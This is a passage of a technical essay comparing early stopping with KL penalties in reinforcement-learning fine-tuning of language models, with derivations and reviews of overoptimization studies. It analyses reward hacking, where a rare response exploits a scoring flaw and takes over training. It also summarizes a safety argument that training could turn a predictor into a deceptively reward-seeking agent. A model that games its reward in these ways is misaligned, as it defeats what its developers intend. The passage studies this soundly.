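compared with t if there were no penalty. With t = 4.4, a β of 0.01 lowers the final success rate from 90% to 89%, and a β of 0.46 lowers it to 43%. As in the quadratic case, dropping a penalty makes little difference if β was far below 1/(ηT).

### When one response scores higher than the others

The bound of ln(1/p₀) requires all successful responses to have the same reward. A 0/1 checker that makes mistakes still meets this requirement if p₀ is the probability of passing the checker. Suppose 10% of responses pass: 9% are correct and 1% are wrong. Endless training gives a policy whose responses all pass. Wrong responses that pass then make up 10% of all responses, up from 1%, but their share of passing responses is still 10%.

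With a graded reward, such as a reward model's score, training indefinitely makes the model converge on the single highest-scoring response y, however rare it was at the start. The KL divergence then approaches ln(1/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) is the probability of y under the starting checkpoint. If that probability is one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats.

Add such a response to the earlier example. Correct answers have a starting probability of 10% and earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a strange response with a probability of one in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring and earns 1.2. The policy changes as follows:

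| Step budget ηT | Probability of the exploit | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 58 | 50% | 7.4 |
| 80 | 99% | 13.6 |

Until ηT reaches about 30, this run looks the same as one with a perfect checker. The success rate is close to 100%, and the divergence has levelled off near ln 10. But the exploit's probability relative to that of correct answers keeps growing by a factor of exp(0.2) for every unit of ηT, and this growth eventually overcomes a starting disadvantage of 100,000 to 1.

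The exploit and the correct answer become equally likely when ηT equals the log of their starting ratio divided by the difference in reward, or 11.5/0.2 = 58. A step limit protects against rare exploits with a small advantage. If the exploit earned only 0.01 more than the correct answer, the two would become equally likely at an ηT of about 1,150. But the developer rarely knows the starting ratio or the difference in reward in advance, and a flat KL curve is no evidence that the policy has finished changing. With the original reward difference of 0.2, a KL penalty of β = 1/58 would allow the same 50% share of exploits, however long the run.

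### How the divergence grows at the start

Write s for the step budget ηT, and let Var_s be the variance of the reward under the policy at that point. Substituting the formula for π_T into the definition of KL gives

KL(s) = s · E_s[r] − ln Z(s),

where E_s[r] is the average reward at s. Differentiating ln Z gives the average reward, and differentiating the average reward gives its variance. Two of the terms cancel, and the rate of growth is

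dKL/ds = s · Var_s.

Early in the run the variance is still close to its starting value, Var₀. Integrating then gives

KL ≈ (ηT)² · Var₀ / 2.

The divergence therefore grows at first with the square of the number of steps. With a starting success rate of 10%, the variance is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, so KL is about 0.045 · (ηT)². The exact values are 0.0005 nats at ηT = 0.1 and 0.0020 nats at ηT = 0.2, about four times as much. At ηT = 1 the exact value is 0.073 nats, higher than the approximation of 0.045 because the variance rises as the success rate approaches 50%. Once the success rate passes 50%, the variance falls toward zero and the divergence levels off.

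The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the divergence is at most (ηT)²/8. This bound holds for any prompt and for graded rewards, and it doesn't require knowing the starting success rate. For example, a run with ηT = 1 stays within 0.125 nats. The bound is the closest thing in this theory to a guarantee based on the step budget alone, although the budget has to be measured in natural gradient units.

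Early in training, the reward gain is about ηT · Var₀, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the divergence grows with the square of that number. Doubling a very short run therefore roughly doubles the reward gain but quadruples the divergence, even if the reward curve looks like a straight line.

Together, the two approximations make the gain in reward proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that Yuntao Bai and co-authors had measured roughly this relation throughout RLHF training, and that their own Bayesian view did not yet explain it. The path of natural policy gradient offers a partial explanation. In the 10% example, the reward gained divided by the square root of the KL is 0.42 at the start, 0.56 at a success rate of 50% and 0.59 at the end. At least for this reward, the gain stays approximately linear in the square root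 of the KL well beyond the range where the derivation applies.

All of this assumes exact gradients. Sampling noise adds random movements that partly cancel, so their contribution to the divergence at first grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. In a noisy run, this contribution could be larger than the reward's, especially near the start.

### Ordinary policy gradient keeps concentrating

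The 0/1 reward is the same for every correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every policy that always succeeds is equally good under this objective, whether it spreads its probability over many solutions or repeats a single one. Which of these policies training produces depends on the training method. Natural policy gradient, unlike ordinary policy gradient, keeps correct answers in their original proportions.

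For a softmax table, the ordinary gradient for a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* derives. Natural gradient removes the factor of probability. Let w be the total probability of wrong answers. The average reward is then 1 − w, so every correct answer has an advantage of w. For two correct answers a and b, the logits grow at rates p_a · w and p_b · w. Their difference is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so

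ln( p_a / p_b ) grows at the rate (p_a − p_b) · w

per unit of ηT. The answer that was already more likely pulls ahead, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Lochab and colleagues prove a result of the same form for GRPO.

Suppose the starting checkpoint gives a 6%, b 4%, and a single wrong answer the other 90%. With exact gradients and very small steps, the run goes as follows:

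| Success rate | Natural gradient ηT | Ordinary gradient ηT | Probability of a (ordinary) | Probability of b (ordinary) | KL in nats (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 8.7 | 34.6% | 15.4% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 17 | 73.5% | 16.5% | 1.86 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 69 | 91.5% | 7.5% | 2.49 |
| 99.9% | 9.1 | 540 | 97.2% | 2.7% | 2.69 |

The two methods have almost the same divergence up to a success rate of 50% (0.52 nats against 0.51), but differ more after that. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by less than one percentage point, while the ratio of a's probability to b's rises from 12 to 36. Although b is a correct answer, it ends up less likely than it was before training. Natural gradient would have raised its probability to 40%.

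Concentration continues because wrong answers disappear slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) states a matching lower bound, so the gap shrinks no faster than that. With a 0/1 reward, this gap is w. The rate of concentration is therefore proportional to 1/t late in the run, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. If w fell exponentially, as it does under natural gradient, the total would be finite. In the example, each tenfold increase in steps eventually multiplies the ratio of a to b by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

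The constant in this rate can make convergence very slow. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports that convergence takes exponential time in the worst case. As in the earlier example of a response that starts at 1%, reward can improve little for a long time before most of the learning, as well as after it.

Ordinary policy gradient also pushes the KL divergence past the bound of ln(1/p₀). In the example, that bound is 2.30 nats, and the run has exceeded it by the time it reaches 99% success. The new limit is ln(1/0.06) = 2.81 nats, where 0.06 is the starting probability of the one answer that ends up with nearly all the probability. For a long response, this limit could be hundreds of nats, because any exact sequence of a thousand tokens is extremely improbable at the start. A group of similar responses is a more useful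 unit, so Lochab and colleagues let each "answer" in their analysis stand for all solutions that use the same strategy.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales all the logit changes for a prompt by the same factor. If the standard deviation is exact, this changes how quickly the run moves through the table above, but not the probabilities in each row. The standard deviation shrinks as wrong answers become rare, so the scaling speeds up the late stage, where most of the concentration happens. Concentration still slows, without stopping, as the success rate approaches 100%, because the advantage falls. Lochab and colleagues describe the drift as growing with the gap between a and b, which is true for a fixed advantage.

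Learning from samples makes the outcome more extreme. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 responses, and when it doesn't appear, it loses probability to the answers that do. Even two equally likely answers do not stay equal, because one will appear more often by chance. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO without a KL penalty, given a small enough learning rate, leaves the model with all its probability on one answer. The same holds for REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient.

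Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulated policy with three correct outputs. Probability concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all outputs started equally likely. They also trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO with an added term that favours an even spread over correct solutions. On AIME 2024 problems, this term raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds by up to 10 percentage points. This suggests that concentration harms the performance of real models, though it is indirect evidence for the exact mechanism.

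A KL penalty would change the end point. The penalized optimum weights every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so a and b keep their ratio of 6 to 4 for any β above zero. This holds only if the training method credits every correct answer. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that, even with a penalty, correct responses with a higher starting probability are more likely to be reinforced. A penalty therefore protects variety less well in a sampled run than the formula implies.

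A small penalty also acts slowly. Near the penalized optimum in this example, ordinary policy gradient restores the ratio of a to b over a step budget of about 2/β. With β = 0.001, that is an ηT of 2,000, whereas the run without a penalty reached 99.9% success at 540. Leaving out such a weak penalty would therefore change the proportions of correct answers very little over a short run. In a run several times longer than 2/β, the penalty would hold a and b near their original ratio, while without it b would keep becoming less likely relative to a.

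## Comparing early stopping with an explicit penalty in experiments

The exact match between a stopping time and a KL penalty holds for natural policy gradient on a table of responses, but developers train neural networks, usually with PPO or GRPO, and often on rewards that contain errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early test under those conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained GPT-3 series models with several penalty strengths and found that the penalty affected response quality much as stopping earlier did. At the same KL divergence, though, penalized models scored higher on the reward they were training on, so the two methods did not produce the same policy.

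### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization requires both the training reward and the quality it stands for, at many points in many runs. Human ratings are too expensive for this. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and called its score the gold reward. They created 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt and always labelling the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy trained only on a proxy's score, so the gold reward could fall while the proxy reward rose.

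In most runs, Gao and colleagues took a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, gave it two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and then trained it with PPO. Only one set of experiments used a KL penalty. After training, they shifted the scores so that the starting checkpoint had an average reward of zero.

The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues caution that errors may be correlated between reward models in a way they are not between a reward model and a person. The setup also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

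### Gold reward rises, peaks and falls

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, the gold reward in the reinforcement-learning runs closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − γ ln d),

where α and γ are fitted constants (γ is unrelated to the penalty strength β). Larger proxy models had almost the same α but a smaller γ, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/γ − 1. The gain is back to zero at ln d = α/γ, which is e ≈ 2.72 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the idealized theory predicts for the start of a run. This means d grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the formula also describes what happens to a run that stops too early or too late:

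| Steps, relative to the best stopping point | KL, relative to the peak | Gain in gold reward, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |

Stopping at half the best number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while running for twice the best number loses 39%. These percentages are rough because they come from the fitted formula and an approximate growth law. The formula is also unreliable very close to the starting checkpoint, where its slope is infinite.

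The best number of steps does not transfer well between models. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but it took more steps to get there. A step limit tuned on the smaller policy would therefore stop the larger one before its peak, whereas a KL threshold would have transferred, though this comparison covers only two policy sizes. A KL threshold does not transfer between reward models, because the KL divergence at the peak depends on the reward model's size and on how many comparisons it was trained on.

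Gao and colleagues also use the formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a run into several shorter ones and training a new reward model before each. If the constants stay the same and the distances d add up, splitting a run into k parts adds γ · d · ln k to the final gold reward. Splitting a run that would have stopped at its peak into four parts would give 2.4 times the gain of the single run. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail once the runs become too short.

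### The same training with a penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient for one policy and one proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. Under the stronger penalties, the KL divergence rose and then levelled off. The curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped for the different coefficients. Judged by gold reward, a penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but levelled off at an earlier point on it. They describe this effect as akin to early stopping.

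The overlap between penalty strengths is a substantive finding because two methods can reach the same KL divergence and earn very different gold rewards. In best-of-n sampling, a developer leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence of the selected responses is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence for the same improvement.

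At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs stopped early. The penalized objective gives one reason to expect this. If a policy maximizes reward minus β times KL, no other policy with the same KL can have a higher reward, because it would also have a higher value of the objective. A penalized run that converges fully therefore ends with the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, and a stopped run can at best equal it.

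In this experiment the KL penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. This only widened the gap between the two, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs. A developer who chose between early stopping and the penalty by training reward would have preferred the penalized model, even though its gold reward was not measurably higher.

Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's limit on each update also restrained the KL divergence somewhat, even in the runs with a KL penalty coefficient of zero. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

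### Questions about the match

Readers questioned the result in the comments on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Leo Gao's forum post summarizing the paper. One asked whether anyone had quantified how closely the gold reward of an unpenalized model stopped at a given KL divergence matches that of a penalized model that converged to the same divergence. Gao replied that the team had only observed that the curves overlapped, and that he was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. He said that some other hyperparameters had not led to the same behaviour, although it had appeared again in other environments.

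The same reader asked for the KL divergence between a stopped model and a penalized one at the same distance from the starting checkpoint, but leogao did not have this number. It would have helped because two policies can each be 10 nats from the checkpoint and still be far from each other. The overlap shows that one judge gave the two kinds of model similar scores on average, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of their outputs.

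Another reader noticed that the different proxy scores imply different policies, which the gold model happens to score equally. On this view, the equivalence should disappear as the proxy improves, because higher proxy reward would mean higher gold reward if the proxy closely approximated the gold model. leogao suggested a different explanation. Runs with a higher penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and those extra steps might exploit the proxy's errors in some additional way. If so, the penalized runs' advantage in proxy reward might disappear with a good enough proxy.

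The argument about converged runs shows that, with a perfect reward, a stopped run cannot get a higher reward than a fully converged penalized run at the same KL divergence. The two could still tie, so the argument does not settle this disagreement. It is relevant to mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where the proxy and the gold standard are nearly the same for the final answer. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty gave no benefit at equal KL with an imperfect learned reward, but this may not hold for a reliable answer checker.

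### A penalty changes the updates themselves

The two methods also differ in a more basic way. Early stopping omits the later updates and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A KL penalty subtracts β times the gradient of the KL divergence from the gradient of the reward, so it can change the direction of the updates as well as their size. It most strongly discourages changes that add a lot of divergence for little reward, and may reverse some of them later in the run. A step limit keeps whatever the model learned first, including changes of this kind.

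The objection is weaker for very short runs. If the starting checkpoint is the reference model, the KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The first update is therefore the same with and without a penalty, and later updates differ only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

In the idealized case of natural policy gradient, runs with and without a KL penalty pass through the same sequence of policies. As in the earlier calculation for a 0/1 reward, the penalty reduces the effective step budget from t to (1 − exp(−βt))/β, and the same holds for graded rewards. In both runs, each response's logit changes by its reward multiplied by a number that is the same for every response, up to a constant that cancels. The penalty therefore only slows the movement and eventually halts it, so early stopping can exactly reproduce any policy the penalized run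 reaches.

If Gao and colleagues' runs had followed the idealized path, the proxy curves would have overlapped, as the gold curves did. The proxy curves did not overlap, so the penalty must have changed the path of training as well as its speed.

Ordinary policy gradient leaves the idealized path even in a simple problem. In the earlier example, two correct answers start at 6% and 4%. An unpenalized run that stops at a 90% success rate has moved 1.86 nats and favours the first answer by 4.5 to 1. The penalized optimum at the same 1.86 nats has a 92% success rate and keeps the original ratio of 1.5 to 1. The divergence from the stopped policy to the penalized one is 0.10 nats. Someone who checked only correctness would see a difference of two percentage points and miss the much larger difference in variety.

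### The argument that the model remains a predictor

The match between early stopping and an explicit penalty has also played a part in an argument about safety. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider using a pretrained language model to predict what text the world would produce, given some evidence. Supplying that evidence, for example through a prompt, is called conditioning the model. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback also conditions the model, so the trained model would still be the original predictor, now conditioned on a statement such as "the following text is helpful". They worry that training might instead turn the predictor into an agent that seeks high reward, perhaps deceptively. A developer can try to choose a safe condition for a predictor, but an agent may keep pursuing its own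 objective whatever the condition.

The KL penalty supports the hypothesis that the trained model can be described as a conditioned predictor, because the optimum under the penalty is a Bayesian update of the starting distribution. A run without a penalty has no such optimum. However, Hubinger and colleagues, citing a result from Gao and colleagues, observe that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a KL threshold. They think the most likely explanation is that some form of KL regularization matters but its exact form does not matter much. If they are right, the hypothesis may describe a model from a stopped run about as well as one from a penalized run.

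Hubinger and colleagues qualify this in several ways. They don't believe that the formal result about convergence to a Bayesian update holds for implicit regularization, though they regard such limiting results as only suggestive of real training. They also note that the experiment measured how much reward the models earned, whereas their hypothesis is about how the models generalize. Like the reader of the forum post, they infer from the higher proxy reward that the penalized models had learned a different policy.

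Mode collapse is another difference between real training and the theory. The model concentrates on one of several equally good responses, which an exact Bayesian update would not do. Hubinger and colleagues take this loss of variety as a sign that real training may depart from the theory in other ways, though they do not consider it dangerous in itself.

They find one more hint in Gao and colleagues' data, where larger policies began with a higher gold reward but otherwise behaved much like smaller ones. One would expect this if greater scale mainly improved the predictor that training then conditions, though they concede that other hypotheses might predict the same pattern.

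The experiment gives this argument only modest support. A small KL divergence on the training prompts is compatible with either a predictor or an agent, because both can give the same answers there. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more plausible if the result of training depends strongly on its starting point, which is a predictor. If it does, a short run has an advantage besides its low divergence, but a KL curve can't show whether it does. The comparison they rely on also stopped training at a measured KL threshold, not after a fixed number of steps.

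*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) argues that a KL constraint to a base policy no longer reliably controls an advanced reinforcement-learning agent if the base policy is a Bayesian model that predicts a trusted policy. If this is correct, a step limit could work as well as a KL constraint and still be unsafe.

### Decline within a single pass over the data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for learning from human preferences without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs in which people marked the better response. For each pair, it computes how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model, subtracts the same quantity for the other response, and multiplies the difference by β. The loss falls as this product grows. The formula is derived from the optimum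 of the KL-penalized objective, so β is meant to play the same role as the penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same quantity in a different loss function. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and measured each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. In the runs with weak penalties, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of one pass over the data, then declined while the divergence continued to grow.

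The stopping time therefore still mattered with a penalty in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the data, which do not determine a unique solution. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first two, with each winning once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy has changed both of their probabilities by the same factor. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives all its probability to the third response, which never appears in the data. Both policies have the same loss, so which one a run approaches depends on how training proceeds.

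Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these results well, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula to the final models for each β, and to a larger set that included four intermediate checkpoints from each run. A good fit to the larger set weakly supports the idea that changing β and changing the stopping time produce similar curves, but they did not test this directly by comparing stopped and fully trained models at matched divergences.

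The results varied with the model and the loss. The smallest model reached much higher divergences at the same β and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Within each model size, training loss and accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used either to decide when to stop. These methods do not sample new responses during training, so the 25% figure cannot be used to set the length of a reinforcement-learning run. It does show that decline can begin well before the end of a run that most developers would consider short.

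### When a small divergence gives no protection

A step limit and a KL penalty both rely on the assumption that a policy close to the starting checkpoint cannot do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail completely. They model the training reward as the true quality of a response plus an error, and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the starting checkpoint's reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that checkpoint.

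The construction raises the probability of a few responses with extreme rewards. Suppose the probability that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so that one in a billion responses scores above 1,000. A policy that produces these responses 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. If the threshold is 100,000 and the frequency is 0.01%, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the average reward has risen even though 99.99% of responses are only as good as before and the rest may be worthless. A developer who stops training at 10 nats would not catch this, because the divergence is far below that limit.

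With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), this trick requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats for a gain of 10, however high the threshold. In general, if true quality is light-tailed, a very small KL divergence keeps average quality close to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues combine the two results to describe what they call catastrophic Goodhart, in which reward grows without limit while quality remains no better than at the start.

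Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found no convincing evidence of heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

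Light tails do not fully explain why overoptimization happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, but Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is probably because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the score is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. With enough noise, the highest scores go to middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, however strongly training selects for the score.

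In theory, a step limit does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. The idealized stopped policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηT · r), and for a heavy-tailed reward the average of this factor is infinite at any positive step budget. Real training is partly protected because it learns from a finite number of samples. If the extreme responses together have a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of encountering one, assuming earlier updates have not made them more likely. At a billion samples, the chance is 63%. A shorter run is therefore less likely to find an extreme response. A KL penalty does not provide the same protection, because once the policy has found such a response, exploiting it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

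The theorem concerns which policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would be more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find a policy with almost no divergence. The problem cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. But bounding the reward can do harm. In Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, real profits are heavy-tailed, and capping the reward would remove the incentive to avoid very large losses.

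## Telling the step limit apart from other causes of small change

A model may stay close to its starting checkpoint for reasons other than a short run. Reinforcement learning samples its training data from the current policy, clips large updates, gets no signal from prompts where every response earns the same reward, and often changes weights by less than their storage format can record. A developer who attributes the small change to the step limit when one of these caused it may stop a run too early. A developer who relies on these other causes may instead train for too long, because some of them, like a step limit, restrain the model less as the run gets longer.

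### On-policy sampling

Supervised fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it can start from the same model and use the same prompts as reinforcement learning, but it trains on answers from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some learned through GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL term, while others imitated example answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The paper compares the two methods' best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

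Reinforcement learning left scores on the old tasks almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on the old tasks, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop in those scores. The step budget is unlikely to explain this difference, because the reinforcement-learning runs made one pass over the prompts and the supervised runs made one or two, with overlapping learning rates. The learning rates for reinforcement learning, 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, were also high for this kind of training.

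To look for a better explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many runs that continued to convergence, which would have cost too much with language models. They built a small test instead. A network learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, and then trained further on the digits alone, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Many different policies can therefore be fully correct. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. With about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method, they measured how much of the variation in forgetting each candidate could explain (R², where 1 is a perfect fit):

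| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL is KL(π₀ ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. It is large when the policy almost never gives responses that the starting checkpoint often gave, whereas the penalty's KL is large when the policy often gives responses that used to be rare. In the language models, forward KL explained less of the variation (71%), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy.

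The low scores for weight change are a problem for the claim that a step limit can substitute for a KL penalty, because the theorems about early stopping bound how far the weights move, and in this test that distance was a poor predictor of forgetting. A step limit may still prevent forgetting if it also keeps the outputs close to the original model's, but a small change in weights is weak evidence that it has prevented forgetting.

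#### Why the source of the data matters

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of REINFORCE trained only on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. On-policy sampling was therefore the important difference. An update based on the policy's own responses reweights what the model already does, whereas an outside answer may be one the model would almost never give.

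A theorem for 0/1 rewards describes policy gradient as two repeated steps. The first conditions the current policy on success, and the second finds the policy closest to the result among those the model can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, measured in the same direction as the KL penalty.

The theorem is stated for a convex family of policies, but its proof also requires an exponential family, in which log-probabilities depend linearly on the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Every policy in the family must give every response some probability, and the family must contain an always-correct policy. Taken literally, these last two conditions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so the always-correct policy can only be a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge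 that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

The theorem does not apply to the earlier example in which ordinary policy gradient came to favour one of two correct answers. Although a softmax table is an exponential family, that run passed the smallest possible divergence of 2.30 nats and headed for 2.81. The theorem assumes that each step completes the move to the conditioned policy, or that the shortfalls from all steps add up to a finite total. A small gradient step makes only a small part of that move, so its shortfall is close to w, the probability of a wrong answer. Under ordinary policy gradient, w shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the total shortfall is infinite.

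The digit experiment supports the same conclusion. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct set of labels closest to the original network's outputs and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling thus favours nearby solutions but does not reliably find the nearest one.

#### A second comparison with different controls

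Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* with Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. With GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 60 percentage points on Countdown and lost nothing on average on the other tests. With supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger Llama, it gained 26 points on Countdown and lost an average of 36 on the other tests.

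The same comparison included open-ended conversation, which multiple-choice exams do not test. The Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, was 42% both before and after reinforcement learning on Countdown. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task reduced it to zero.

Those GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so Chen and colleagues repeated them without it. The trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Removing GRPO's advantage calculation reduced the gains but did not cause severe forgetting. Clipping cannot explain the results either, because each update came directly after sampling, so clipping never took effect. On-policy data is therefore the most likely cause.

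This is good evidence that a penalty can be unnecessary in a short run. It is weaker evidence that the short run replaced the penalty, because supervised fine-tuning made the same number of passes and forgot far more. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. A step budget therefore restrained supervised training mainly by limiting what the models learned.

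Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation between forward KL and lost performance was 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, with some large exceptions. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a forward KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After supervised training on general knowledge, the same model had a forward KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. KL values from different training tasks may not be comparable, so a KL threshold chosen for one task could be misleading on another.

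The supervised run with the small divergence used the model's own correct answers, sampled once before training. With unlimited samples, this data would match the starting checkpoint's distribution conditioned on success, which is the nearby solution in the theorem. But Chen and colleagues drew only five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. The model probably forgot because it learned those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues drew new samples before each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. The data therefore has to stay close to the current policy, but it doesn't have to come from the latest version.

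#### What happens in a longer run

On-policy sampling is the best candidate for a restraint that would still hold in a longer run. It continues for as long as training does, and its advantage remained when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network to convergence. With a 0/1 reward, the idealized limit of ln(1/p₀) on the KL used in the penalty also does not depend on run length.

On-policy sampling does not pull the policy back to where it began, however, because each batch comes from the current policy. Chen and colleagues show this in a simulation where one bell curve represents old knowledge and another moves toward a new task. Reinforcement learning left the old curve mostly intact when the target was near, but began to disturb it as they moved the target farther away. Their language-model runs lasted only about 190 to 310 updates, if batch size is counted in prompts, so they do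 not show what happens after thousands of updates.

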